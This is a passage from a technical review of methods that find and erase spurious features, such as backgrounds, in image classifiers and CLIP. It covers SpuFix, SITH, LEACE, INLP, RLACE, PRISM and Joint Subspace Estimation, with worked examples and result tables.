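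The position of the spurious components varied between classes. In the lists that Neuhaus and colleagues show, the forest behind mountain bikes is component 1, the hummingbird feeder is component 2, and the leaves around koalas are component 3. Deleting the first component of every class would have removed the forest but missed the other two. The method uses variance only to choose which components people inspect.

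### Subtracting only the positive part

To correct the classifier, Neuhaus and colleagues use a method they call SpuFix. If $S_k$ is the set of spurious components for class $k$, the new score is

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\, 0\}$$

Unlike projecting the components out, this keeps their negative contributions. It also changes only the score of class $k$, so other classes can still use the same features.

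Suppose a feeder adds 5 to the hummingbird score and one training image in five has a feeder. The average contribution is then 1, so $\alpha$ is 4 for an image with a feeder and −1 for an image without one. SpuFix subtracts the 4 but not the −1, so the feeder now raises the score by 1 instead of 5. Subtracting the −1 as well would eliminate the feeder's effect, but it would do so by adding 1 to the hummingbird score of every image without a feeder.

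By the same arithmetic, if a feature is either present or absent and a component captures it exactly, SpuFix leaves a share of the feature's effect equal to the share of the class's training images that contain it. The feeder is fully visible in about 15% of the hummingbird images, so little of its effect would remain. But 95% of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set are on water, so SpuFix would leave about 95% of the water's effect. SpuFix suits spurious features that appear in a small share of a class's images, the kind Neuhaus and colleagues were most interested in, and would probably do little for Waterbirds.

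SpuFix also transfers to other networks without anyone inspecting them. For each spurious component, Neuhaus and colleagues run the class's training images through both networks and find the direction in the new network's weighted features, $\tilde\psi_k$, that varies most closely with $\alpha_l$:

$$b_l \propto \sum_{s} \alpha_l(x_s)\,\big(\tilde\psi_k(x_s) - \bar{\tilde\psi}_k\big)$$

This direction is a weighted sum of the new network's centred features, in which images with a large $\alpha_l$ count most. Different components' directions may not be at right angles, so the method fits the directions jointly by least squares before subtracting the positive parts.

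### Spurious ImageNet and its AUC

To measure the effect, Neuhaus and colleagues built a dataset called Spurious ImageNet. It covers 100 classes, with one spurious feature and 75 real photographs for each. Each photograph shows the spurious feature without the class object, such as a flag without a flagpole. They ranked photographs from a large public collection by $\alpha_l$. They kept a photograph if at least two of four chosen networks assigned it to the wrong class and two people agreed that the object was absent.

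For each class, an AUC compares the network's predictions on these photographs with its predictions on ImageNet test images that do show the object. The AUC is the probability that the network gives the class a higher probability for a random image of the object than for a random image of the spurious feature alone. A network that ignores the spurious feature should score 1. The robust ResNet-50 scored 0.279 for "flagpole", so in about 72% of such pairs it gave "flagpole" a higher probability for the image without one.

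The table gives the mean AUC over the 100 classes for some of the networks tested. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes.

| Network | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after SpuFix (%) | Mean AUC before | Mean AUC after SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 used for the inspection | 57.4 | 56.8 | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| Another robust ResNet-50 | 57.9 | 57.2 | 0.651 | 0.764 |
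| ResNet-101 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8 | 84.8 | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 87.0 | 87.0 | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| BEiT-L, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 88.6 | 88.6 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| EVA-G, first trained on other large datasets | 89.8 | 89.8 | 0.919 | 0.925 |

For the inspected network, the AUC rose in 95 of the 100 classes, and for "flagpole" it rose from 0.279 to 0.819. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Neuhaus and colleagues don't consider all of this a real loss, since some of the new errors are on images where cropping has removed the object and the network had been relying on the object's surroundings.

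Larger networks gained much less, only partly because they had less room to improve. SpuFix closed 36% of the gap to a perfect AUC for the inspected network but only 7% for EVA-G. The transfer step can work well, since the other robust ResNet-50 gained almost as much as the inspected one. The matched directions probably fit less well in networks with a different design or training.

 

Training data mattered more than SpuFix did. For ConvNeXt-L, SpuFix raised the AUC from 0.803 to 0.819, while pre-training on ImageNet-21k raised it to 0.910. Neuhaus and colleagues suggest this is because ImageNet-21k has separate classes for some of the spurious objects, including flags and bird feeders, so a network has to learn to tell them apart from flagpoles and hummingbirds.

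The result for the inspected network is partly circular, because SpuFix cuts the same quantity that was used to rank the photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore collected 30 more pictures of feeders, Venetian-style buildings and flags without using any network to filter them. The original network gave the spurious label to 21 of the 30, and the corrected network gave it to seven. The sample is small, but it suggests that the improvement is real.

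A model with a high AUC can also misclassify many images, because AUC depends only on which images score higher. A ConvNeXt-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", yet it labelled more than 70% of the pictures of handwriting without a quill as "quill". These pictures scored only slightly lower than pictures of real quills.

Later work suggests that generated images can be a harder test than the photographs in Spurious ImageNet. *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) generated 75 images for each of several classes and gave them to four classifiers. For every class tested except "flagpole", these images triggered the wrong label more often than the photographs did. *Corner Cases* (2025) notes that researchers know less about how well such fixes work when the object's size and position change.

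### Scoring CLIP's singular vectors with a language model

Human inspection takes time, and Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, replace the person with a language model. Their method, SITH, works on CLIP's weights instead of its features. CLIP's image network contains attention heads, which collect information from different patches of an image and add it to a running total that later becomes the image's vector. A matrix $W$ determines what each head adds, and singular value decomposition splits it into separate channels:

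$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

For each channel, the head takes the dot product of its input with $u_i$, multiplies the result by $\sigma_i$, and adds that amount of $v_i$ to its output. Setting $\sigma_i$ to zero switches off only that channel. Other heads can still write to $v_i$, so this doesn't remove the direction from the features altogether, as projecting it out would.

The last four layers of the version they tested have 4,096 of these channels. SITH processes them as follows:

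1. Describe each $v_i$ with five terms from ConceptNet, a database of about 1.35 million words and phrases. The algorithm picks terms one at a time, favouring those that match the part of the vector not yet explained and that resemble the terms already chosen. One vector's terms include "ocean beach", "surf culture" and "southern california".
2. Have GPT-5-mini, a language model, rate from 1 to 5 how likely the terms are to refer to an outdoor scene or location.
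3. Set $\sigma_i$ to zero for every vector that scores 3 or more.

Gentile and colleagues then classified the Waterbirds images without training on them, by checking which class name CLIP matched to each picture.

| Change to CLIP | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Same number of singular values, chosen at random, set to zero | 72.0 | 45.1 |
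| Whole heads removed (TextSpan) | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Background-related vectors removed (SITH) | 82.7 | 70.6 |

The random deletions slightly worsened the results, so the gain comes from which vectors SITH removes. TextSpan, an older method that describes whole heads using a large set of images, gets most of the benefit. Its worst-group accuracy is 2.6 points lower than SITH's, which would be about 17 images if the worst group is one of the two waterbird groups in the test set. The case for inspecting individual vectors instead of whole heads is therefore fairly weak on this dataset.

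### Testing for structure before naming concepts

People and language models can both find a theme in a component that reflects only noise. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, address this with a statistical test. They take each image's position along the leading singular vectors of CLIP's image features and rescale the positions so that every direction has equal variance. If the features contained no meaningful directions, rotating each image's position at random would not change the overall pattern. They compare the real positions with many randomly rotated copies, using two measures of how strongly the images cluster along particular directions.

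The features of ImageNet photographs differed clearly from their rotated copies, while the features of pure noise images did not (p = 0.62 and 0.81 on the two measures). Because the test applies to the whole set of features, a positive result means that some meaningful directions exist, but it doesn't establish that any particular concept is one of them.

To find the directions, Zhao and colleagues use Varimax, a rotation that gives each image high scores on a few concepts and scores near zero on the rest. In one of their examples, an unrotated component mixed furniture with animals, while its rotated counterpart showed butterflies feeding on flowers. They also prove that Varimax recovers the true concepts, apart from their order and sign, under certain assumptions, including that an image's scores on different concepts are statistically independent. A spurious correlation violates this assumption,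 since a high score for "lake" makes a high score for "duck" more likely. The proof therefore doesn't cover spurious features, and support for using Varimax on them has to come from experiments.

For Waterbirds, they split the features of a smaller CLIP model into 50 concepts and matched each concept to captions that named a bird and a background. If a concept's best-matching captions shared a background but named different birds, they treated the concept as spurious and set its coefficient to zero. They used similar procedures for CelebA, with eyeglasses instead of sex as the spurious attribute, and for iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs in which the camera's location is the spurious attribute.

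| Features | Waterbirds average (%) | Waterbirds worst group (%) | CelebA average (%) | CelebA worst group (%) | iWildCam accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.8 | 38.1 | 81.2 | 74.2 | 6.2 |
| Rebuilt from all 50 concepts | 85.5 | 39.0 | 78.1 | 74.9 | 3.8 |
| Rebuilt without the spurious concepts | 89.6 | 60.7 | 82.6 | 75.1 | 18.8 |

The middle row separates the effect of removing concepts from that of compressing the features. Removing concepts accounts for nearly all of the 22.6-point gain in the worst group on Waterbirds, but added only 0.2 points on CelebA. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found more generally that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another, so the Waterbirds results are weak evidence about other datasets.

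The worst-group gain is almost the same as SITH's 22.7 points, but the two experiments used different versions of CLIP. They may also have used different images, because Zhao and colleagues list 4,795 images for Waterbirds, which is the size of the training set. Neither experiment fitted a new classifier after the removal, so we don't know from them whether a new classifier would go back to using the background.

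### What inspection misses

Some components respond to both the object and its surroundings, and the methods treat these in opposite ways. Neuhaus and colleagues mark a component as spurious only if it mainly shows something other than the class object, so they would probably keep one that is half hummingbird and half feeder. SITH would probably delete a comparable mixture. Its prompt gives the list "mountain peak", "hiker" and "hiking boots" as an example of a score of 3, which is enough for deletion, although only the first is a place. Keeping mixed components leaves some spurious signal in the classifier, but deleting them may remove information about the object.

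People also disagree about which features are spurious. Neuhaus and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one by Singla and Feizi, in which five people voted on individual neurons. For the class "groom", four of the top five neurons responded to very similar images, but the majority vote labelled three of them spurious and one a genuine feature of the class. Three of these four votes were split 3 to 2. Neuhaus and colleagues avoid this inconsistency by requiring their two labellers to agree. However, the second labeller checked only the components that the first had marked, so this step could remove false alarms but not recover components the first had missed.

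The number of spurious features a search finds also depends on its rules. Singla and Feizi counted features that were not harmful on their own, so they reported 630 in 357 classes, nearly twice as many as Neuhaus and colleagues. Yet they reported none for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including "hummingbird". Several of the top neurons for a class often responded to the same images, which left fewer chances to notice other features. Principal components overlap less because they are at right angles to one another.

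The labellers saw only ten of the 2,048 components for each class. This shortlist favours features that trigger the class by themselves, so it could easily leave out a feature that affects the prediction only in combination with others. A feature that looks the same in every training image of a class wouldn't appear in any component, because it doesn't vary.

The two CLIP methods search more narrowly because someone has to name the problem first. SITH's prompt is about outdoor scenes and gives a list of kitchen and living-room terms the lowest score, so the method would keep an indoor background that happened to predict the label. Its descriptions are also incomplete. Gentile and colleagues found that even 50 terms did not fully reproduce every vector, and the language model saw only five. Replacing the last layer's vectors with their reconstructions barely changed accuracy on several ordinary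 datasets, so the missing part may not matter much for everyday classification, but it could contain a spurious signal that has no everyday name. Someone would also have to know about a feature like the hospital-specific tokens in chest X-rays before writing the prompt. Class-wise neural PCA has the advantage here because a labeller can notice an unexpected object in the pictures without having named it beforehand.

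## Erasing every direction that predicts the spurious attribute

If every training image has a background label, we can use the labels to find and delete the directions along which land and water images differ, instead of guessing which components encode the background. Most of the methods come from language research, which used them to remove gender from word vectors, but the mathematics is the same for image features.

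### Simple estimates of the direction

The simplest estimate of the direction is the difference of group means, which is the difference between the average features of all images with water backgrounds and those of all images with land backgrounds. Another option is to train a linear probe to predict the background and use its weights as the direction.

A third option is to use matched pairs. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) subtracts the vectors of paired words that differ mainly in gender, such as "he" and "she". It uses the leading principal component of these differences as the gender direction and removes it from the vectors of words that should be gender-neutral. For images, a matched pair could be the same bird pasted onto two backgrounds.

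These estimates can differ, as in this example adapted from *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023). Let $y$ be $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, let $a$ be $+1$ for a water background and $-1$ for a land background, and let all four combinations be equally common. The features are $x_1 = y$ and $x_2 = y + a$.

| Group | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 2 |
| Waterbird on land | 1 | 0 |
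| Landbird on water | −1 | 0 |
| Landbird on land | −1 | −2 |

The mean is $(0, 1)$ for water images and $(0, -1)$ for land images, so the difference of means is $(0, 2)$. Matched pairs give the same difference. But the background equals $x_2 - x_1$, so a probe would learn the weights $(-1, 1)$. The probe uses $x_1$, which contains no information about the background, to cancel the bird signal in $x_2$.

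The best direction for detecting an attribute isn't necessarily the direction in which the attribute moves the features. Projecting out the difference of means leaves $(y, 0)$, which keeps the bird and removes the background. Projecting out the probe's weights instead leaves $y + a/2$ in both positions, which still includes some of the background.

In a skewed training set, the difference of means also reflects the type of bird, because most images on water show waterbirds. In the earlier two-feature example with a 95% skew, its direction is about $(0.41, 0.91)$, almost the same as the first principal component. Matched pairs avoid this because both images show the same bird, but someone has to make them.

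### INLP: train a probe, delete its weights, repeat

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the attribute from the features.
2. Project the probe's weights out of the features, so that this probe can no longer tell the images apart.
3. Train a new probe on the projected features and project out its weights too.
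4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common value.

For an attribute with two values, each round removes one dimension. In the example above, the first round leaves $y + a/2$, which is 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 for the four groups in the table. A probe that predicts "water" for values above 1 is still right for three of the four groups, so INLP runs a second round. That round removes the only remaining direction, and with it the information about the bird. Projecting out the difference of means instead would have erased the background information in one step.

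Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors, using the 7,500 words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two sets apart fell from 100% to 49.3%. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

Later results suggest that much of that number comes from the procedure itself. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues projected out only the difference of means. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as INLP's 35 rounds did and changed the words' nearest neighbours less. INLP did better on WEAT, a test for stereotyped associations between words, so the extra rounds may have removed something relevant that a linear gender classifier doesn't measure.

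The number of rounds matters because repeated projections eventually shrink the features to zero, as *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out.

### RLACE: a game between a projection and a probe

INLP chooses each direction to suit the current probe, without considering what the next probe could do. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, instead fix the number of directions $k$ in advance and look for the projection that leaves even the best probe with a high loss. Their method, RLACE, is based on this game:

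$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_k}\ \sum_{n} \ell\big(a_n,\ \theta^\top P z_n\big)$$

Here $z_n$ is an image's feature vector, $a_n$ is its attribute, $\theta$ is the probe's weights, and $\ell$ is the probe's loss. $\mathcal{P}_k$ is the set of projections that delete $k$ directions. The method chooses $\theta$ to minimize the loss and the projection to maximize it.

This set is awkward to search because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. RLACE therefore allows any symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 that add up to a fixed total. An eigenvalue of 0 deletes a direction, 1 keeps it, and anything in between shrinks it. The algorithm repeats three steps:

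1. Hold $P$ fixed and adjust the probe slightly to reduce its loss.
2. Hold the probe fixed and adjust $P$ slightly to increase the loss.
3. Replace $P$ with the nearest matrix in the allowed set.

The cut-off $k$ must still be chosen. Ravfogel and colleagues recommend the smallest $k$ that maximizes the probe's loss, to limit the damage to the features.

When the probe minimises squared error, the game has an exact solution with $k = 1$. The direction to delete is $X^\top a$, the covariance between the features and the attribute, where the rows of $X$ are the centred feature vectors. INLP would first remove the direction of the least-squares regression weights, $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top a$, which is generally different. Ravfogel and colleagues use this result to prove that INLP may remove more directions than necessary.

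### LEACE and why one direction is enough

Belrose and colleagues found an exact solution that also covers classification. It relies on the fact that no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the average feature vector is the same for every value of the attribute.

One half of the proof starts with any linear predictor and a convex loss. The predictor's average loss on the images on water is at least the loss at its average score for them. Because the predictor is linear, that average score is its score for the average water image. The same is true of the land images. If the two average images are identical, they get the same score, and guessing that score for every image does at least as well as the predictor.

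The rank result follows from this. Code the attribute as 1 for water and 0 for land, let $p$ be the share of images on water, and let $\delta$ be the difference between the two means. The covariance between features and attribute is then

$$\text{Cov}(z, a) = p(1-p)\,\delta$$

The difference $\delta$ between the two means is a single vector. A linear map makes the means equal exactly when it sends $\delta$ to zero, so it only has to remove one direction. An attribute with $m$ values has at most $m-1$ linearly independent differences between its means, so the map has to remove at most $m-1$ directions.

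Belrose and colleagues used LEACE and INLP to erase a word's part of speech, which has 18 categories in their data, from the features of BERT, a language model. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds. After INLP, a classifier could still predict the part of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

Many linear maps send $\delta$ to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the features least on average:

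$$r(z) = z - W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(z - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean feature vector and $W$ whitens the features, giving them equal variance in every direction. $\Pi$ is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the whitened features covary with the attribute, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. If the attribute has two values and the covariance matrix $C$ of the features is invertible, the formula simplifies to

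$$r(z) = z - \delta\;\frac{\delta^\top C^{-1}(z-\mu)}{\delta^\top C^{-1}\delta}$$

The vector $C^{-1}\delta$ is proportional to the weights of a least-squares probe. LEACE therefore uses the probe's weights to measure how much of the attribute an image contains, and subtracts that amount along the difference of means.

In the four-group example, $\delta = (0, 2)$ and the fraction is $(x_2 - x_1)/2 = a/2$. LEACE subtracts $(0, a)$ and leaves $(y, y)$. Projecting out the difference of means leaves $(y, 0)$, which also removes the background but discards the bird signal in $x_2$. The average squared change to the features is 1 for LEACE and 2 for the projection.

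This matters if the network keeps its old last layer. A layer that used only $x_2$ would still recognise the birds after LEACE, but not after the ordinary projection, which would leave no information in $x_2$. The difference disappears if someone fits a new linear classifier without regularisation, since both versions contain the same information.

A test on short biographies shows that refitting can also bring back some of the bias. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's features, then measured how often a classifier correctly identified each person's profession and how much that rate differed between men and women.

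| Features and classifier | Accuracy (%) | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Original features | 79.3 | 0.198 |
| Erased features | 77.3 | 0.084 |
| Erased features, classifier refitted | 78.1 | 0.158 |

Refitting recovered 0.8 points of accuracy but also brought back about two-thirds of the gap that the erasure had removed. This happened even though no linear predictor of gender could beat a constant guess on the data used for the erasure.

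### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to average loss, so a linear classifier can still beat chance on accuracy. Suppose one feature is 2, −1 and −1 for three water images and −2, 1 and 1 for three land images. Both classes have a mean of zero, yet a classifier that answers "water" for negative values and "land" for positive ones is right for four of the six images.

A nonlinear classifier may also still recover the attribute after erasure. After INLP had reduced the linear classifier to chance on word vectors, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy. This is less of a problem when only a linear last layer uses the features, but it matters if the erasure happens earlier in the network.

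*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured these gaps on newer vision models. It used CelebA, but with 85 pairs of facial attributes instead of only hair colour and sex. In each pair, one attribute was the task and LEACE erased the other. The features came from CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP (which, like CLIP, learns from pictures and captions) and MAE (which learns by filling in hidden parts of images). The table shows how predictable the erased attribute remained, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. Each range covers the four models' averages.

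| Attempt to predict the erased attribute | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, images used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear probe, new images | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network, new images | 0.863–0.903 |
| Better of the two, given the task label and scored within each class | 0.860–0.900 |

The first row is true by construction, so a probe at chance on the fitting data is not evidence that the erasure will work on new images. The second row shows the effect of estimating the means from a finite sample. According to He and colleagues, the remaining squared error grows with the ratio of features to images. For a ResNet-50, this ratio is about 0.43 on the Waterbirds training set and 0.013 on CelebA's, so erasure is probably much less exact on Waterbirds.

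The last row concerns a limitation that Ravfogel et al. noted in 2020. An attribute can be unpredictable across the whole dataset but predictable within one class. Their example was gender, which might be hidden overall but still recoverable among nurses. They suggested training each INLP probe on examples from a single, randomly chosen class. He et al. prove that when the attribute correlates with the class, no method can remove it linearly both overall and within each class while keeping a linear signal for the class.

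LEACE only slightly reduced the linear probe's AUROC for the task on most CelebA pairs. The loss came mainly from comparisons between images with different values of the erased attribute, which contributed 0.011 to 0.014. In the third of pairs with the strongest correlation, they contributed 0.031 to 0.039. He and colleagues also tried TC-LEACE, a variant that equalises the means within each class and removes up to two directions. It reduced the loss to between 0.004 and 0.007 over all pairs, but the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On chest X-rays, where the correlation was much stronger, TC-LEACE recovered most of what LEACE had lost.

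These experiments measured how much of the attribute remained and overall task performance, but not worst-group accuracy, so they don't show whether LEACE would improve a blond-hair classifier's accuracy on its worst group.

The guarantee also depends on the correlation in the data. Suppose we delete the difference of means in the earlier two-feature example. On data with the 95% skew, a threshold at zero on the remaining number predicts the background correctly 51% of the time. On balanced data, such as the Waterbirds test set, the same threshold with its answers swapped is correct 71% of the time. The means were equal in the skewed data only because the bird and background signals cancelled out there.

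Erasure affects only the labelled attribute. With the labels "land" and "water", LEACE makes the average features of the two groups equal, but the features of forest and bamboo backgrounds, both labelled "land", can still differ.

### Directions from text prompts

CLIP's text network turns a caption into a vector in the same space as the image features, so a caption that describes a background can supply a direction to remove, with no need to label images.

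In *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023), Chuang, Jampani and colleagues wrote prompts for the spurious attribute and projected the resulting directions out of the vectors for class captions such as "a photo of a landbird". A calibrated version also moves the vectors of captions closer together when they name the same class with different spurious attributes. CLIP scores an image against a caption by taking the dot product of their vectors, so the caption vector acts like a last layer's weights. Projecting the directions out of the caption vector is again equivalent to projecting them out of the image vector, apart from any rescaling of the vectors' lengths.

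Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, have a language model suggest the spurious attributes from the class names. The simpler of their two methods, PRISM-mini, encodes each suggestion as a vector, makes these vectors the columns of a matrix $A$, and applies

$$P = I - A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$$

to both images and captions. The middle term is necessary because the prompt vectors are not usually at right angles. The number of directions removed is the number of suggestions, less any that are redundant.

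The full PRISM method has the language model write scene descriptions that combine every class with every suggested attribute. It then learns a matrix $P$ that makes descriptions of the same class similar across backgrounds, with a penalty when the similarity between descriptions of different classes on the same background exceeds a set margin. This matrix can reshape the features in ways other than deleting directions.

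Molahasani and colleagues compared the methods on the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP.

| Method | Waterbirds average (%) | Waterbirds worst group (%) | CelebA average (%) | CelebA worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 89.3 | 36.4 | 87.6 | 72.8 |
| Chuang and colleagues, projection | 86.4 | 45.3 | 87.0 | 71.1 |
| Chuang and colleagues, calibrated | 84.5 | 68.8 | 86.2 | 76.1 |
| PRISM-mini | 92.6 | 69.5 | 84.4 | 82.6 |
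| PRISM | 93.6 | 84.2 | 86.9 | 84.0 |

Plain projection with hand-written prompts gave a modest gain on Waterbirds and a small loss on CelebA. PRISM-mini also uses plain projection but did much better on both, so the choice of prompts seems to matter a lot. The full PRISM method gained nearly 15 points more than PRISM-mini on the worst Waterbirds group, but only 1.4 on CelebA.

PRISM's accuracy also depends on which language model it uses. On the worst CelebA group, it reached 84.0% with suggestions from GPT-4o but only 58.9% with Llama 3.2, which is lower than CLIP scored without any correction. Someone without group labels would have no direct way to notice this. Molahasani and colleagues found that a margin of 0.6 gave the best worst-group accuracy, but choosing a margin this way requires images with group labels, even though the method itself needs none.

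These methods assume that CLIP's text vectors contain the same bias as its image vectors. To test this, Molahasani and colleagues used CLIP to classify written descriptions of birds in different places. Accuracy was only 33.1% and 41.9% for the two groups in which bird and background conflicted. With real images, accuracy was 38.3% for one of these groups but 87.6% for the other, so the bias in text only partly resembles the bias in images.

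### Text directions contain other things

Dai and Joshi (2024), in *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, argue that text vectors are unreliable for this purpose because they contain more than the words describe. They compared captions with images that didn't show the thing the caption named, using 800 to 1,000 images of each of several animals and landscapes. "A photo of a camel" was more similar to images of deserts than to images of pastures, and "a photo of a cow" was more similar to pastures. Captions about landscapes also matched images of the animals that usually live there. Deleting the "desert" direction would therefore probably remove some information about camels too. They found no clear difference for dogs in forests and deserts, so the problem varies between concepts.

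They then tried removing backgrounds from Waterbirds images. For each image, they projected out a single vector, taken either from a caption describing its type of background or from a photograph of a background. They classified the result with CLIP's usual class captions.

| Vector projected out | ViT average (%) | ViT worst group (%) | ResNet average (%) | ResNet worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
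| None | 90.4 | 35.7 | 92.9 | 36.1 |
| Caption for land or a body of water | 86.3 | 17.5 | 92.1 | 26.6 |
| Caption for forest, bamboo forest, lake or ocean | 89.4 | 46.6 | 93.1 | 44.2 |
| Random photograph of land or water, to match | 87.0 | 54.8 | 86.4 | 66.8 |
| The background actually used in the image | 87.6 | 55.5 | 87.7 | 75.2 |

Using the general captions greatly reduced accuracy on the worst group, while using the specific ones raised it. Using photographs raised it more, but also lowered average accuracy more. All four removals require knowing each test image's background, so they show what the directions contain but are not practical remedies.

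Dai and Joshi also tested a version that needs no background labels. They trained a linear probe on the original ViT features, then projected out 20 random nature photographs before applying the probe. The probe's worst-group accuracy rose from 72.3% to 82.4%. For the ResNet, the same method raised worst-group accuracy only from 61.4% to 62.8%.

Contamination may not be the only reason captions did worse than photographs. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, note that CLIP's image and text vectors lie in separate regions of the space, and they subtract each set's average before comparing them. Without this correction, a caption vector includes an offset that is common to all text and unrelated to the caption's subject. PRISM-mini's results also show that text directions can work well on Waterbirds,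 at least when a method removes several at once.

The CelebA results raise a more serious doubt. Dai and Joshi trained a linear probe to recognise blond hair, and again projected out one vector before applying the probe. As a control, they included a caption of random letters and digits.

| Vector projected out of ViT features | Average (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 47.2 |
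| Caption of random characters | 94.0 | 61.7 |
| Caption naming the opposite sex | 93.8 | 61.7 |
| Caption naming the person's sex | 93.8 | 68.3 |
| Photograph from Waterbirds | 93.8 | 58.9 |
| Photograph of a bald person of the same sex | 87.6 | 83.9 |

Removing the text vector of a meaningless caption raised worst-group accuracy by 14.4 points, compared with 21.1 for the caption naming the right sex. If the worst group is blond men, that difference is 12 of the group's 180 test images. The common offset is a likely explanation. If every image has a similar component along a text vector, deleting it shifts all the scores for "blond" by about the same amount, and the probe may answer "blond" more often. That would help blond men without removing any information about sex. A gain from a text-derived direction is therefore weak evidence of erasure unless it clearly exceeds the gain from a meaningless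 caption.

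## Protecting the task's directions while erasing

When bird and background are correlated, removing everything that predicts the background also removes some information about the bird. Holstege and colleagues (2024) therefore argue that the only safe way to find the background's directions is to look for the bird's directions at the same time. Their method, Joint Subspace Estimation (JSE), removes a direction only if it predicts the background better than it predicts the bird.

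This means giving up linear erasure, because the bird that JSE leaves in place still helps to predict the background.

### Two classifiers at right angles

JSE fits two logistic regressions to the frozen features at once. One predicts the background $a$ with weights $w_s$, and the other predicts the bird $y$ with weights $w_t$:

$$\min_{w_s,\,w_t,\,b_s,\,b_t}\ \sum_i \Big[\ell\big(a_i,\ w_s^\top z_i + b_s\big) + \ell\big(y_i,\ w_t^\top z_i + b_t\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to}\quad w_s^\top w_t = 0$$

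Here $\ell$ is the logistic loss. The constraint keeps the two weight vectors at right angles, which discourages the background classifier from using the bird and the bird classifier from using the background. It assumes only that the network represents bird and background along different directions, so the two can still be correlated.

A single pair of directions is rarely enough, because the network may spread each property over several. JSE therefore repeats the fit in two nested loops:

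1. Fit the pair of classifiers.
2. Test whether the bird direction really belongs to the bird. If it does, project it out of a working copy of the features and go back to step 1.
3. When a bird direction fails its test, take the latest background direction. By now it is at right angles to every bird direction found so far.
4. Test the background direction. If it passes, add it to the list of directions to remove, project the whole list out of the original features, and start again from step 1. If it fails, stop.

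The last step is to project out the listed directions and fit a new linear classifier to what remains. The order of the loops matters little. On Waterbirds with a 90% correlation, swapping them changed worst-group accuracy from 87.8% to 87.1%. Keeping only the bird directions, instead of deleting the background ones, gave 86.9%.

### The tests that set the cut-off

To test a direction $v$, JSE reduces each image to the single number $v^\top z$ and fits two small logistic regressions to it, one for the background and one for the bird. A background direction has to meet both of these conditions:

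- it predicts the background with a lower loss than a constant guess
- its loss for the background is lower than its loss for the bird.

Bird directions must pass the same tests with the roles reversed. INLP, which deletes one probe's weights after another, applies only the first condition, so it keeps deleting as long as anything correlates with the background. The second condition stops JSE from deleting bird directions.

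Both conditions are one-sided significance tests at the 5% level, normally on validation images. Let $\bar d_g$ be the average difference between the two losses in group $g$, $s_g^2$ its variance across images, and $n_g$ the number of images. The test statistic for a difference of zero is

$$t = \frac{\tfrac14 \sum_g \bar d_g}{\sqrt{\tfrac1{16}\sum_g s_g^2/n_g}}$$

JSE weights the four groups equally, regardless of size. In skewed data, a direction that encodes only the background also predicts the bird for most images, and only the rare groups distinguish it from a bird direction. When Holstege and colleagues used a simple average over images instead, JSE did worse at high correlations. With equal weights, however, the smallest group usually contributes most of the uncertainty.

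The tests also determine $k$, the number of directions to remove. But they can misclassify a direction if one label is inherently easier to predict than the other. For example, if backgrounds are much easier to predict than birds, a bird direction could predict the background with lower loss than the bird and be mistaken for a background direction. Holstege and colleagues allow for this by comparing the difference in losses with a nonzero threshold estimated from the first pair of classifiers. In a simulation where one label was much easier to predict than the other, this prevented a drop in accuracy at a correlation of 0.9.

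### What the right angle achieves

The earlier two-feature example shows how far the constraint goes. The features were $x_1 = y + \text{noise}$ and $x_2 = 2a + \text{noise}$, and bird and background agreed in 95% of images. With unlimited data, the pair of perpendicular directions with the lowest total loss is about $(0.96, 0.27)$ for the bird and $(-0.27, 0.96)$ for the background. Deleting the background direction leaves

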